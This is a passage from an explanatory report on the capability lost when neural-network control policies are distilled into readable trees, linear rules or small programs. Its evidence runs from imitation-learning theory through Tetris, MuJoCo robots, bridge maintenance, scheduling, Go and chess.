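The guarantee for DAgger follows from the lemma. Suppose the learner's error rate on the states it reaches itself is ε, and each mistake adds at most u to the loss if the expert takes over afterwards. The total loss is then at most uTε. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows in proportion to T. With u = 3, ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the loss is at most 3 units, compared with a bound of 100 for ordinary imitation. But if a mistake can ruin the rest of the run, u can be as large as T and the bound is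 again εT².

DAgger suits distillation well because researchers can query the neural network for its action in as many states as their computing time allows. But it doesn't remove every loss, because the error rate ε can't fall below that of the best imitator the form allows, and that imitator need not be the policy with the highest reward. VIPER, the tree-training method that fell far short of the best tree on the icy grid, already collects data the way DAgger does.

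### When the form cannot copy the expert

Later work shows that a long horizon does not by itself make imitation fail. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied ordinary imitation from recorded runs, with a training method that raises the probability the learner gives to the expert's actions. Language models learn to predict the next word in the same way. They assumed that the class of policies available to the learner contains the expert. For an expert that never acts at random, the loss is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

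8R × log(2M/δ) / n

where R is the largest total reward possible in a run, M is the number of policies in the class and n is the number of recorded runs. The horizon does not appear. If each step can earn one point, R equals T, so the loss in points grows in proportion to T rather than T².

The proof is based on whole runs instead of single steps. Until the first disagreement, the learner and the expert pass through the same states, so the chance of any disagreement is the same whichever one is in control. The loss can't exceed R times that chance. Training on whole runs can make this chance small, even when the runs are long.

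A small checkable form has an advantage here because it contains few policies. A tree with three levels has seven tests and eight leaves. If there are 100 possible tests and four actions, there are at most 100⁷ × 4⁸ such trees, a number whose logarithm is only about 43. With δ at 0.05 and 10,000 recorded runs, the bound is less than 4 per cent of R, however many steps each run has.

The assumption that one of those trees is identical to the expert is a problem because a small tree that imitates a large network usually can't reproduce it exactly, even on short runs. In most of Foster and colleagues' experiments, the assumption was true by design because the learner had the same network architecture as the expert. Longer runs did not increase the loss on a simulated walking robot or an Atari game. The loss did grow with the length of the sequence on a task of closing open brackets in the right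 order, apparently because longer sequences need a more complicated expert.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied the case where the class does not contain the expert. They measured the gap between the learner's runs and the expert's with a statistical distance that also limits the difference in any score between 0 and 1. If the best policy in the class is at distance ε, standard training over T steps can produce one at distance ε√T, up to a constant factor. A distance of 0.01 could become roughly 0.1 over 100 steps and roughly 1 over 10,000, where it no longer guarantees anything about the score.

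In those cases a good policy exists within the permitted form, but imitation doesn't find it, so the growth with the horizon is search loss. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that no method that adds up a separate penalty for each step can avoid this growth in general, even if it trains on the learner's own states. A different method avoids it in principle but takes an impractical amount of computing. For one class of linear models, they showed under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can do much better, although extra computing can bring a modest improvement.

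These limits apply to imitation, not to Vos and Verwer's solver, which searches for the tree with the highest reward. A policy can also match the expert's reward without matching its actions. Foster and colleagues constructed a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated random pattern, but the second action can make up for a poor first one. A learner that trains on the states it reaches itself can ignore the pattern, learn the simple correction and lose no reward. They call the example somewhat contrived, but it shows that feedback can make a simple policy sufficient even when such a policy cannot imitate the expert.

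### Control problems with simple solutions

Some control problems have a provably simple optimal policy. The best-known case is linear control with quadratic cost, where the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the action, plus a random disturbance, and the cost of each step is a sum of squares. The optimal action is then a weighted sum of the state variables, so a linear map has no representation loss.

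A one-variable case shows why. Let x be a ship's distance from its planned course and u the correction at each step. The next position is x + u plus a disturbance, and each step costs x² + u². Suppose the cost of all later steps, starting from position x, is Px² plus a constant for future disturbances. The best correction minimises

u² + P(x + u)²

which gives u = −x × P/(1 + P). For the cost to have the assumed form, P must equal 1 + P/(1 + P), so P is about 1.618 and the best correction is −0.618x. The helmsman should steer back by 62 per cent of the current error at every step, and no neural network can do better.

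The exact coefficient matters little, like the exact weights in a scoring rule. If the helmsman corrects a share k of the error, the average cost per step is (1 + k²)/(2k − k²) times the variance of the disturbance. Correcting half the error raises this cost only 3 per cent above the minimum, and correcting 80 per cent raises it 6 per cent. Halving the best coefficient, from 0.618 to 0.309, raises it 30 per cent.

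This tolerance disappears if the system is unstable. Suppose the ship's error doubles at each step unless someone corrects it, so the next position is 2x + u plus a disturbance. The same calculation gives a best correction of −1.618x. With only half that correction, the error still grows by 19 per cent a step and is about 39 million times as large after 100 steps. Halving every weight in a scoring rule, by contrast, leaves its ranking of people unchanged. Coefficients that are only roughly right can therefore work well for prediction but fail to keep an unstable system under control.

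Stock control is another example. Suppose a shop can restock every morning, customers wait if it runs out, each unsold unit costs 1 a day to store and each unmet order costs 8 a day. Daily demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. A ninth unit is worth stocking because it meets an order on 20 per cent of days, saving 1.6 a day on average, and sits unsold on the other 80 per cent, costing 0.8. A tenth is not worth stocking because it would save 0.8 and cost 0.9. The best policy is therefore to fill the stock up to nine every morning. Looking further ahead does not change this policy, because the shop can return to nine the next day whatever happens. If every delivery also carries a fixed charge, the best policy has two numbers, a level at which to reorder and a level to fill up to.

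The linear rule is optimal only if the controller knows the full state and nothing limits the size of its actions. MountainCar breaks the second condition because the car's engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill. The stock rule can fail if deliveries take several days and customers go elsewhere instead of waiting, because the best order then depends on every delivery already on its way. These examples prove that a simple policy is sometimes enough for a sequence of decisions, but they don't show how often.

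### Why most decisions in Tetris are easy

Tetris is a harder test because nobody has found its optimal policy. Pieces of seven shapes fall one at a time into a grid 20 cells high and 10 wide. The player chooses where each piece lands, full rows disappear, and the game ends when there is no room for another piece. *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (Algorta and Şimşek, 2019) puts the number of states at about 7 × 2²⁰⁰.

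Even so, a short formula plays it well. Pierre Dellacherie, who described himself as an average player, tuned this one by trial and error:

```
score = − 4 × holes − wells − row transitions
        − column transitions − landing height + eroded cells
```

The Tetris controller scores every possible placement of a piece and picks the highest. Holes are empty cells beneath filled ones, wells are deep narrow gaps, transitions count changes between filled and empty cells, and the eroded cells term rewards placements that complete rows. Five of the six weights are 1 or −1, so the formula is close to the unit weighting that Dawes studied. The controller cleared 660,000 rows per game on average. Later researchers added a few features and set the weights by computer, reaching 35 million and then 51 million rows, although small differences in the rules make Tetris scores hard to compare.

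*Why Most Decisions Are Easy in Tetris* (Şimşek, Algorta and Kothiyal, 2016) attributes this success to three properties found in the game's choices. Each lets a player pick the option that a weighted sum would rank first without knowing the exact weights.

- Simple dominance means that one placement is at least as good as another on every feature and better on at least one. Only the signs of the weights matter.
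- Cumulative dominance also uses the order of the weights. One placement must be at least as good on the most important feature, on the total of the top two, on the total of the top three and so on, with at least one strict advantage.
- Noncompensation means that the most important feature on which two placements differ points to the same choice as the full sum. The less important features don't reverse it.

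Şimşek (2013), in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, illustrates cumulative dominance with coins. One pile has 6 one-dollar coins, 4 fifty-cent coins and 2 ten-cent coins, and another has 3, 5 and 1. The first pile doesn't simply dominate, because it has fewer fifty-cent coins. But its running totals of 6, 10 and 12 are all higher than the other pile's 3, 8 and 9, so it is worth more under any positive values that keep the coins in the same order. Noncompensation is certain when every feature is yes-or-no and each weight is larger than the sum of the smaller ones, as with 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. It can also occur with other weights.

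Şimşek found these properties in ordinary prediction too. Across 51 datasets, simple dominance settled a median of 16 per cent of comparisons between two cases, and cumulative dominance settled a median of 62 per cent. In a median of 85 per cent of comparisons, the most important feature that differed between the cases gave the same answer as the full weighted sum. This helps to explain why crude weights often work.

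In Tetris, the median number of possible placements is 17. Removing every placement that another dominates reduces the median to 3 under simple dominance and to 1 under cumulative dominance. A player who knows only the signs and order of the weights therefore has one placement left to consider in at least half of all decisions.

These figures measure agreement with a good linear controller, which may itself choose badly, and they depend on the features it uses. A reviewer for ICML, the machine-learning conference that accepted the 2016 paper, worried that the lesson was merely that "with good feature engineering, sequential decision-making is easy". The history of Tetris supports this, because much of the difficulty was in choosing the features. An early controller that used only the number of holes and the height of the pile cleared about 30 rows on a slightly smaller grid. Algorta and Şimşek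 reported in 2019 that no deep-learning system had learned to play well from the raw grid.

Algorta and Şimşek add that existing controllers still play far worse than experts who have no time pressure. They give no scores for such players, and comparing rows cleared would be impractical. Each row has ten cells and each piece has four, so clearing 51 million rows takes about 128 million pieces, or four years of continuous play at one piece a second. The shortfall is easier to understand in versions of the game that give extra points for clearing several rows at once, because the player has to build a deep well and wait for the long piece to fill it. Algorta and Şimşek think a weighted sum is probably not the best form for this kind of planning. A simple rule can therefore be excellent at surviving but perform much worse when the goal rewards preparation.

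### Where the loss should be largest

Noise reduces the possible loss in control, as it does in prediction, because a complicated policy can't benefit from details that are unpredictable. The largest losses should therefore occur on tasks with little noise. The exception is a task with no noise where every run starts in the same state, because a policy then always meets the same sequence of states and has to act well only in those.

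A long horizon is most dangerous when errors are irreversible. Suppose a policy makes a mistake on 0.1 per cent of steps. If each mistake loses it one point out of the thousand it would otherwise earn, the share of points lost is the same however long the run lasts. If each mistake is fatal, the policy survives 90 per cent of runs of 100 steps but only about one in 22,000 runs of 10,000 steps. Tetris controllers survive for millions of decisions because most poor placements are correctable, as when a hole in the pile opens up again once the rows above it are cleared.

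The number of state variables also matters. MountainCar has two, and nine coefficients were enough for a complete policy. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiments has 17 state variables and six joints to control, so a linear policy needs 102 weights and six constants. A tree with three levels has only seven tests, so it can't test all 17 variables. The raw count can mislead, however, since six features summarise the 200 cells of a Tetris grid well enough for good play. A large loss is more likely when many variables matter in combination and nobody knows how to summarise them.

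Rare mistakes do more harm against capable opponents. In Tetris, the pieces are random, so a policy that chooses badly in one position out of a thousand will seldom meet that position. A strong opponent can look for such positions and steer the game towards them, perhaps in every game. The average in the lemma is over the states that occur, which now depend partly on the opponent. A policy's results against random or weak opponents may therefore greatly understate what it would lose against a strong one.

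## Losses measured on simulated control tasks

Most measurements of capability loss in control tasks come from three families of simulated tasks. Classic control tasks, such as MountainCar and balancing a pole on a cart, usually have fewer than ten state variables. Robot tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where the policy sets the forces at a robot's joints to make it walk, hop or swim. The third family is Atari video games. Researchers can run any policy in a simulator as often as they like, so they can score a network and a readable policy under the same conditions.

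### Distilling a network into a tree

The standard way to get a readable policy is to first train a neural network by trial and error until it scores well. Researchers then let the network act, record its action in every state it visits, and fit a small decision tree to these records. They use DAgger to add the states that the tree itself reaches, and refit the tree. After several rounds, they keep the tree that performs best.

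Plain DAgger treats every recorded state as equally important. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which gives more weight to states where a wrong action is costly. It weights each state with the two quantities from the performance difference lemma, which many networks learn to estimate:

w(s) = V(s) − (the lowest Q(s, a) of any action a)

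VIPER weights each state by the reward that the worst action would lose if the network took over afterwards, and it draws training examples in proportion to these weights. Suppose the worst push loses 2 points when the pole is nearly upright, because the network could easily recover, and 150 points when the pole is about to fall. VIPER would then pick the near-fall state 75 times as often as the upright one. It fits the tree to these examples with CART, a method from 1984.

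Bastani and colleagues constructed a task in which an imitation method that only counts disagreements with the expert would choose a policy that earns nothing. That policy always goes left, and it agrees with the expert in almost every state it visits. The method would prefer it to a policy that always goes right, which disagrees with the expert in a large share of states but earns a total reward less than one point below the maximum.

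VIPER's trees matched the networks' perfect scores on the pole task, a simplified Pong, and Atari Pong. The trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and were about a tenth the size of those from plain DAgger. A tree with hundreds of nodes is too large to read in full, but Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a solver can quickly prove properties of them.

In the simplified Pong, a ball bounces off three walls, and the policy moves a paddle along the open bottom edge. On a poster about this work, Bastani and colleagues report that they distilled a network of 600 neurons into a tree of 31 nodes. To prove that the tree never misses, they had to check only that a ball starting anywhere in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps, because the same result then applies after each return. The tree had a perfect score in ordinary test runs, but the solver took less than five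 seconds to find a starting position on the right from which the ball gets past the paddle. Lengthening the paddle slightly removed the fault.

In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Imitation learning from neural networks with continuous action spaces using regression trees*, Cichocki (2025) tested plain DAgger, which lacks these weights, on a pole-balancing task with runs of up to 10,000 steps. One tree balanced the pole for all 10,000. Another, from a few rounds later, had a very similar structure and a similarly low average error on the training data, but dropped the pole after 597 steps on average. Once a tree balances well, it rarely gets close to a fall, so the new records contain few of the near-fall states, which matter most. VIPER's weighting addresses this problem, but its standard form compares a fixed list of actions, whereas the push in Cichocki's task could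 have any strength within a range.

### Linear policies for walking robots

*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) showed that policies could control the MuJoCo robots by setting each force to a fixed weighted sum of the state variables, with no neural network and no memory of earlier states. The training method runs the robot once with a small random change added to the weights and once with the same change subtracted, then moves the weights towards whichever version got more reward. Mania and colleagues added three refinements to this method. The most important was putting all the state variables on a common scale, without which the method could not train the hardest robot, a humanoid.

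The linear policies matched the best published results on all the walking tasks. On the humanoid task, which has hundreds of state variables, they scored more than 11,500 points, the highest score reported at the time. Compared with the best results published by 2018, the measured loss was therefore zero or negative.

The humanoid's policy is still not readable. It uses more than 6,000 weights to set 17 forces from 376 state variables, and a person can follow the arithmetic but can't understand the policy as a whole. Training was also unreliable. Mania and colleagues repeated it on the humanoid from 100 random starting points. Half of the runs reached 6,000 points within 21 minutes, but training often produced policies that did not score well consistently.

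Recht (2018) concluded in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* that if random search over linear policies does this well, the benchmarks are more about exploiting approximations in the simulator than about learning a reasonable way to walk. A small loss on such a task may therefore be weak evidence about the loss on a real robot.

### Forty thousand small policies

The broadest comparison is the benchmark by Kohler and colleagues that produced the MountainCar policy. They took ready-trained networks from a public library for 16 tasks: eight in classic control, four MuJoCo robots and four Atari games. They distilled the networks into four forms:

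- linear maps
- ordinary decision trees with 4 to 128 nodes
- oblique trees of the same sizes, in which each test compares a weighted sum of variables with a threshold
- very small neural networks.

They repeated this with different amounts of data and different versions of imitation learning, with and without VIPER's weights, which gave roughly 40,000 policies. About 35,000 were for classic control, 5,000 for robots and only 400 for Atari games.

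The small policies almost always matched the networks they imitated on classic control tasks, but on average they did not match the networks on the robot tasks and Atari games, even with the best imitation method for each family. Plain imitation from the network's own runs did worse than DAgger, as expected from theory.

Kohler and colleagues also took the best policy of each form on each task and ran it 100 more times, because averages over all forms and sizes include many policies that nobody would choose. Some fairly readable policies solved Pong, which has 20 state variables, and HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot with 17, but none solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180.

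To find out which tasks have good readable policies, they trained a model to predict readability from seven features of a task, such as the length of a run and the network's score. The number of state variables was the best predictor, accounting for 81 per cent of the model's predictive power for reading time and 36 per cent for policy size. These percentages are rough because there were only 16 tasks. Part of the link arises because the code for a linear map or a network gets longer with each state variable it has to process, however easy the task is.

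No form was best on every task. Small networks tended to score highest on classic control tasks and trees on the Atari games. The best combination of score and readability came from a small network in a simulated moon landing and from a tree in Pong. In the moon landing, policies could become more readable up to a point without losing reward, and in Pong only policies above a certain level of readability solved the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that a simple form prevents the policy from fitting chance patterns in the training data. If so, the poor scores of the less readable policies are a search loss, because a larger tree or network can express almost anything a smaller one of the same form can.

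Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, allowed much larger trees, with up to 1,024 leaves. These are the average rewards of ten networks and the trees distilled from them, together with the number of state variables that Kohler and colleagues list for each task:

| Task | State variables | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 2 | −101 | −102 |
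| MountainCar, continuous force | 2 | 94 | 94 |
| Pendulum | 3 | −174 | −207 |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 500 | 488 |
| Acrobot (two-link pendulum) | 6 | −84 | −86 |
| Moon landing | 8 | 149 | 233 |
| Moon landing, continuous thrust | 8 | 262 | 236 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 355 | 355 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees earn nearly as much reward as the networks, or more, on the tasks with up to eight variables. On the two robots with 17 variables, they lose 44 and 54 per cent of the network's reward. Ringer and Tokic think the limit on the number of leaves is probably responsible, and expect that larger trees could do better on Walker2d. A tree with a thousand leaves is already far too large for a person to check, and larger trees would be even harder to read.

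They then cut the trees down step by step and tested each smaller version in the simulator. On most tasks, the reward fell little at first and then dropped sharply. On the moon landing task with continuous thrust, a tree with 32 leaves earned 206 points, or 78 per cent of the network's score, while a larger tree with 120 leaves earned 155. Rewards on this task varied widely between runs, so part of this unevenness may be due to chance.

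### Trees small enough to read

Cichocki's thesis measured how small a distilled tree can be before it performs worse than the network it was distilled from. On pole balancing and on Swimmer, a worm-like robot, trees with 12 leaves matched the network. On Hopper, a one-legged robot with 11 state variables, the network scored 3,766, while trees with fewer than 50 leaves all scored below 1,000 and trees with 1,000 leaves scored about 3,000. Swimmer can't fall over, whereas a Hopper run ends when the robot falls, so the difference between the tasks could come from irreversible mistakes as well as from Hopper's larger number of variables.

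A second Delft bachelor's thesis found an even larger loss on similar robots. Polenciuc (2025), in *Decision Trees vs. Ensembles in Regression-Based Offline RL*, trained trees only on recorded runs, without letting them practise in the simulator. This matters for uses such as choosing insulin doses, where practice would be dangerous. The nine tasks combined three robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d) with three sets of recordings of differing quality. The scores below are averages over the nine tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert:

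| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tree with up to 3 levels or 8 leaves | 8.0 |
| Tree with up to 5 levels or 32 leaves | 10.7 |
| Tree with up to 20 levels and 1,024 leaves | 29.3 |
| Tree with up to 30 levels and any number of leaves | 63.6 |
| 1,000 boosted trees | 76.8 |

The trees that a person could plausibly audit retained only 10 to 14 per cent of the ensemble's score. A single tree became competitive only when it was far too large to read, and even then not on every task. It beat the ensemble on one Hopper task, 79.9 to 66.0, but on one HalfCheetah task it scored 47.4 to the ensemble's 87.2. Giving each joint its own tree raised the average score for trees of up to 1,024 leaves from 29.3 to 38.1, but a person would then have several trees to check.

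The comparison is with boosted trees, so the loss against the best neural network could be larger or smaller. Poor data alone can't explain the gap, because the ensemble learned from the same recordings. But these trees weren't trained to recover from their own errors, so some of the loss is probably search loss.

Polenciuc's trees are also harder to interpret than their structure suggests. Each policy takes a target for total reward as an extra input. Someone has to choose the initial target, which then falls as rewards come in, so the same tree can take different actions in the same physical state. In one set of runs on Hopper, lowering the initial target from 0.90 to 0.85 cut a tree's score from 114 to 59. Polenciuc reports the best result over all the targets tried, so the table shows each policy's performance with a well-chosen target.

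### When training and reading use different trees

Ordinary trees are hard to train by the gradual adjustments that work for networks, because a small change to a threshold often changes no action. One solution is to train a soft tree, which follows both branches at each test and blends their answers in proportions that shift smoothly as the state changes. Soft trees are hard for people to read, so after training each blend has to become a yes-or-no test.

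*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* measured what this replacement costs. Its soft trees used a weighted sum of all the variables at each test, and the conversion kept only the variable with the largest weight. These are the average rewards on its four tasks, including one in which drones track wildfires and a small battle in the video game StarCraft II:

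| Policy | Pole on a cart | Moon landing | Wildfire | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 500 | 87.7 | −86.7 | 6.6 |
| Soft tree | 500 | 97.9 | −32.0 | 6.6 |
| Soft tree after conversion | 499.5 | −88 | −36.4 | 4.2 |
| Ordinary tree imitating the best policy | 66.3 | −280.9 | −67.9 | −3.0 |

Converting the policy to a tree barely reduced performance on the pole-balancing task but severely reduced it on the moon-landing task. Training had optimised a different policy from the tree people read, so the loss is not necessarily all due to the limits of small trees.

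*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduced SYMPOL, a method that avoids the conversion. From the start, it trains a tree of yes-or-no tests, each on one variable, using a reinforcement learning algorithm common for networks. People read the same tree that was trained, so no capability is lost between training and reading. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), SYMPOL was consistently among the best readable methods and scored significantly higher than other ways of learning trees on several tasks, especially the moon landing and a pendulum. Trees worked best where the state variables are categories, which a single test can separate cleanly. These comparisons with other readable methods show that better training can recover some of the loss, but they don't measure how much remains relative to a strong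 network.

Another remedy is to harden a soft tree gradually during training, so that the final conversion changes very little. Moayyedi and Yang (2026) did this for bridge maintenance in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*. The state is the share of a bridge's steel girders in each of four conditions, from best to worst. Each year the policy chooses between doing nothing, maintenance, repair, rehabilitation and replacement, which cost 0, 10, 100, 1,000 and 2,000 units. The aim is to minimise the total cost over 200 years, including the expected cost of a collapse, with costs discounted by 3 per cent a year.

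They trained a soft tree with more than 9,000 coefficients, and a penalty on large weights made most of its tests redundant. After they removed these, a single test remained. With s₁ as the share of girders in the best condition and s₂ as the share in the next best, the whole policy is:

```
if 5.72 s₁ − 0.663 s₂ ≤ 3.88:  repair
otherwise:                     maintenance
```

The second term hardly matters. The policy repairs when s₁ is at most 68 per cent if no girders are in the second condition, and at most 71 per cent if all the remaining girders are. An engineer could remember the rule as "repair unless more than about 70 per cent of the girders are in top condition".

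Over 1,000 simulated bridges, the network's average cost was 1,541 units, the soft tree's 1,577 and the one-test tree's 1,594. The one-test tree, which is the readable policy, therefore cost about 3.5 per cent more than the network. Roughly two-thirds of that gap was already present in the soft tree, before it was converted to the one-test tree. A bridge's starting condition strongly affects its cost. If the runs were independent, this variation makes the gap less than two standard errors, so the true loss could be close to zero. The loss could also be larger than 3.5 per cent if a better network exists, since Moayyedi and Yang did not compute the optimal policy.

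Two conventional readable policies did worse than the one-test tree on a fresh set of runs. The policy that acts on the bridge's most common condition cost 34 per cent more, and the one that acts on an estimate of structural reliability cost 11 per cent more. All three are short enough to memorise, so someone who had seen only the conventional policies would have greatly overestimated how much performance is lost by making a policy readable.

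The one-test tree never selects rehabilitation or replacement, even for a bridge in terrible condition. Moayyedi and Yang added a rule by hand that selects rehabilitation whenever more than 10 per cent of the girders are in the worst condition. The average cost fell from 1,591 to 1,561, but this difference too is small enough to be due to chance. The task suits a simple policy because it has only four state variables and a poor choice one year can usually be corrected the next. Its costs and some of its transition probabilities are assumptions, and Moayyedi and Yang say bridge owners would have to check them before using the rule.

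### Weak networks and ready-made inputs

Several of these comparisons use networks far weaker than the best available. The moon landing task is usually considered solved at 200 points, but the network in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* scored only 87.7, and the one that Ringer and Tokic started from scored 149. Beating such a network is not evidence that a tree would match a good one.

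The thresholds in Kohler and colleagues' benchmark can similarly hide losses. A policy counts as having solved HalfCheetah if it scores 3,000 points, about a third of what Ringer and Tokic's network scored. On Hopper, Kohler and colleagues lowered the standard threshold from 3,800 to 2,000 because one of the pretrained networks scored only 2,200. Cichocki's network scored 3,766 on the same robot. A policy can therefore count as having solved a task despite losing nearly half of the achievable reward, or more.

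The choice of network can even change the sign of the loss. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, wrote policies for job-shop scheduling, where a factory has to order the steps of many jobs on its machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible. Their programs choose repeatedly between five standard rules, such as "shortest step first", using five summary numbers such as the share of machines that are free. One program they print has two conditions, three possible rules and twelve coefficients. The figures below show how much longer the schedules were than the best known ones, on four sets of a standard benchmark:

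| Jobs × machines | Network choosing between the same rules | Program | Best network that builds schedules directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.0% | 9.1% | 6.5% |
| 30 × 15 | 17.7% | 11.3% | 9.5% |
| 50 × 15 | 14.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| 100 × 20 | 7.1% | 1.0% | 1.7% |

On all four sets, the program easily beats a network that chooses between the same five rules. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the network being hard to train, because its reward arrives only when the schedule is complete. The program loses on three of the four sets to the best networks that build or improve schedules directly. Those networks can produce schedules that no sequence of the five rules would give.

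Hu and colleagues also gave the program an advantage that most policies in use would lack by training it separately on each scheduling problem, with 10,000 trial schedules for each. Because the problems involve no randomness, the program had to choose well only along one sequence of states in each. Its results therefore don't show how well one fixed program would handle a new set of orders every morning.

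The measured loss looks too small if the networks used for comparison are weak, and too large if the readable policies are poorly trained. Kohler and colleagues fitted their trees and small networks with default settings and tried no tree with more than 128 nodes. Their distillation found no adequate small policy for Seaquest, but this doesn't prove that none exists.

Nearly all these tasks also give the policy meaningful inputs. For the Atari games, Kohler and colleagues used a version that lists the objects on the screen, and VIPER's Pong tree received similar quantities instead of pixels. For StarCraft II, researchers condensed the game into 37 numbers describing the player's own units and the visible enemies. Bastani and colleagues consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems, since most proofs already need a model of the system in terms of such quantities. A robot with a camera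 would still have to obtain these quantities from images, which can add further loss, as it did in Boxing.

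## Losses measured in board games, driving and aircraft collision avoidance

Board games and transport are a fairer test than most of the simulated tasks because experts had spent years, in some cases decades, refining readable rules for Go, chess, car-following and aircraft collision avoidance before learned or computer-optimised policies became alternatives.

### Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with roughly 35 and 80 in chess. A program cannot examine every continuation, so it needs a quick way to tell which moves are worth examining.

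In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a linear model and a neural network for their program AlphaGo. They trained both to predict the moves played in games between strong human players.

The linear predictor adds up weights for small patterns of stones and for a few handwritten features that encode common-sense rules of play. The patterns cover the eight points around a candidate move and a diamond of twelve points around the opponent's last move. Each point is either empty or holds a black or white stone whose group has one, two, or at least three adjacent empty points, which makes seven possibilities per point. Eight points therefore allow more than five million arrangements in principle, too many for a reader to go through, although a reader could look up the weight of any one pattern.

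The linear predictor got 24.2 per cent of the human moves right, and the network got 57.0 per cent right in its most accurate configuration. The version that AlphaGo used in matches got 55.4 per cent right and took 4.8 milliseconds per position. The linear predictor took 2 microseconds, so it was about 2,400 times as fast.

The linear form explains only part of the gap in accuracy. The linear predictor trained on 8 million positions, and the network on 28.4 million from a different server. Silver and colleagues also designed the linear predictor for speed and gave it less expert knowledge than the best Go programs of the time had. One of those programs, Crazy Stone, had reached 35 per cent accuracy with a large linear predictor built on a database of common patterns. The test games were different, but this result suggests better patterns could close about a third of the gap.

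Much of the rest probably comes from how much of the board each predictor uses. The network has 13 layers, and its score for a move can depend on stones up to 13 lines away. The linear predictor uses only the area within one line of the move and the area around the previous move. Whether a group of stones survives often depends on stones much further away. The network also relied little on expert-designed inputs, since it still predicted 55.7 per cent of moves correctly when given only the board and the recent moves.

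Small differences in accuracy had large effects on play. When networks chose moves without looking ahead, one with 54.6 per cent accuracy won 36 per cent of its games against the match network, and one with 55.9 per cent won 67 per cent. But a more accurate network could be too slow. Averaging a network's output over eight rotations and reflections of the board raised its accuracy from 55.9 to 57.0 per cent and took 55 milliseconds per position. With a fixed time per move, AlphaGo with this slower network won only 5 per cent of its games against the match version.

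AlphaGo's search tries out sequences of moves and spends more effort on those that the predictor favours. It gives each move a bonus proportional to

P / (1 + N)

where P is the probability that the predictor gives the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. A strong move to which the predictor gives 1 per cent starts with a thirtieth of the bonus of a move at 30 per cent, so the search may hardly look at it.

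To judge the resulting positions, AlphaGo combines a second network with playouts, which are fast simulated games in which the linear predictor chooses the moves for both sides. Silver and colleagues ran a tournament between versions with different parts removed, each with five seconds per move:

| Choice of moves to examine | Judgement of positions | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Network and playouts | 2,890 |
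| Network | Playouts only | 2,416 |
| Network | Network only | 2,177 |
| Linear predictor | Network and playouts | 2,077 |
| Linear predictor | Playouts only | 1,457 |
| Network, without search | None | 1,517 |

Replacing the move network with a slightly larger linear predictor lowered the rating by 813 points, a gap at which the weaker program should score about 1 per cent. The move network, playing without any lookahead, won 78 per cent of its games against the version that searched without a neural network, so search could not make up for a poor choice of moves to examine. But removing the playouts, which used a linear rule, lowered the rating by 713 points, so that rule was still very useful where speed mattered more than accuracy.

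Computing power accounts for some of AlphaGo's lead, because only its networks could use the eight graphics chips, but it was still well ahead with just one. With one chip and two seconds per move, AlphaGo was rated 2,181. Crazy Stone, the strongest of the older programs in the tournament, was rated 1,929 with 32 ordinary processors and five seconds per move. The 252-point gap corresponds to an expected score of about 81 per cent for AlphaGo.

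Go has nearly every property that should make the loss large, including no noise, many variables that matter in combination, and strong opponents.

### Chess

A chess engine examines many possible sequences of moves and uses an evaluation function to score the position at the end of each. It then works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. Until 2020, the leading engine, Stockfish, used a handwritten evaluation function that added up terms for concepts such as king safety. Volunteers had tuned it for years by running huge numbers of test games.

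The Chess Programming Wiki lists a technique called tapered evaluation, in which a term in the evaluation function can change in value as pieces leave the board. For example, a king in the centre might count as −0.5 pawns in the middlegame, when it is exposed to attack, and +0.3 pawns in the endgame, when it can help other pieces. Halfway between the two, it would count as −0.1. A chess player can follow each term and argue about its value.

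This makes the evaluation readable, but not the engine's choice of move. A move depends on scores for millions of positions, too many for anyone to retrace by hand. Chess results therefore measure how much capability is lost by keeping one component readable inside a policy that people can't fully check either way.

In August 2020 Stockfish added a small neural network that computes the same kind of score from basic inputs. It had learned from the engine's evaluations of millions of positions after moderately deep searches. Because a move changes only one or two pieces, the network is designed to reuse most of its previous calculation, which lets it run quickly on an ordinary processor.

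Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* gives the results of 60,000 games between the two versions, each with ten seconds plus a tenth of a second per move. The network version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264. Counting a draw as half a point, it scored 63 per cent. Expected score and Elo difference D are linked by

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

so 63 per cent corresponds to a lead of 93 points. In another 40,000 games, with twice the time and eight processor threads, the lead was 89 points. The network version lost 7 per cent of those games instead of 14, mainly because more of them ended in draws.

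Both versions had the same thinking time, but Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, reported that the network version examined about half as many positions per second. If both had examined the same number, the network's lead would presumably have been larger.

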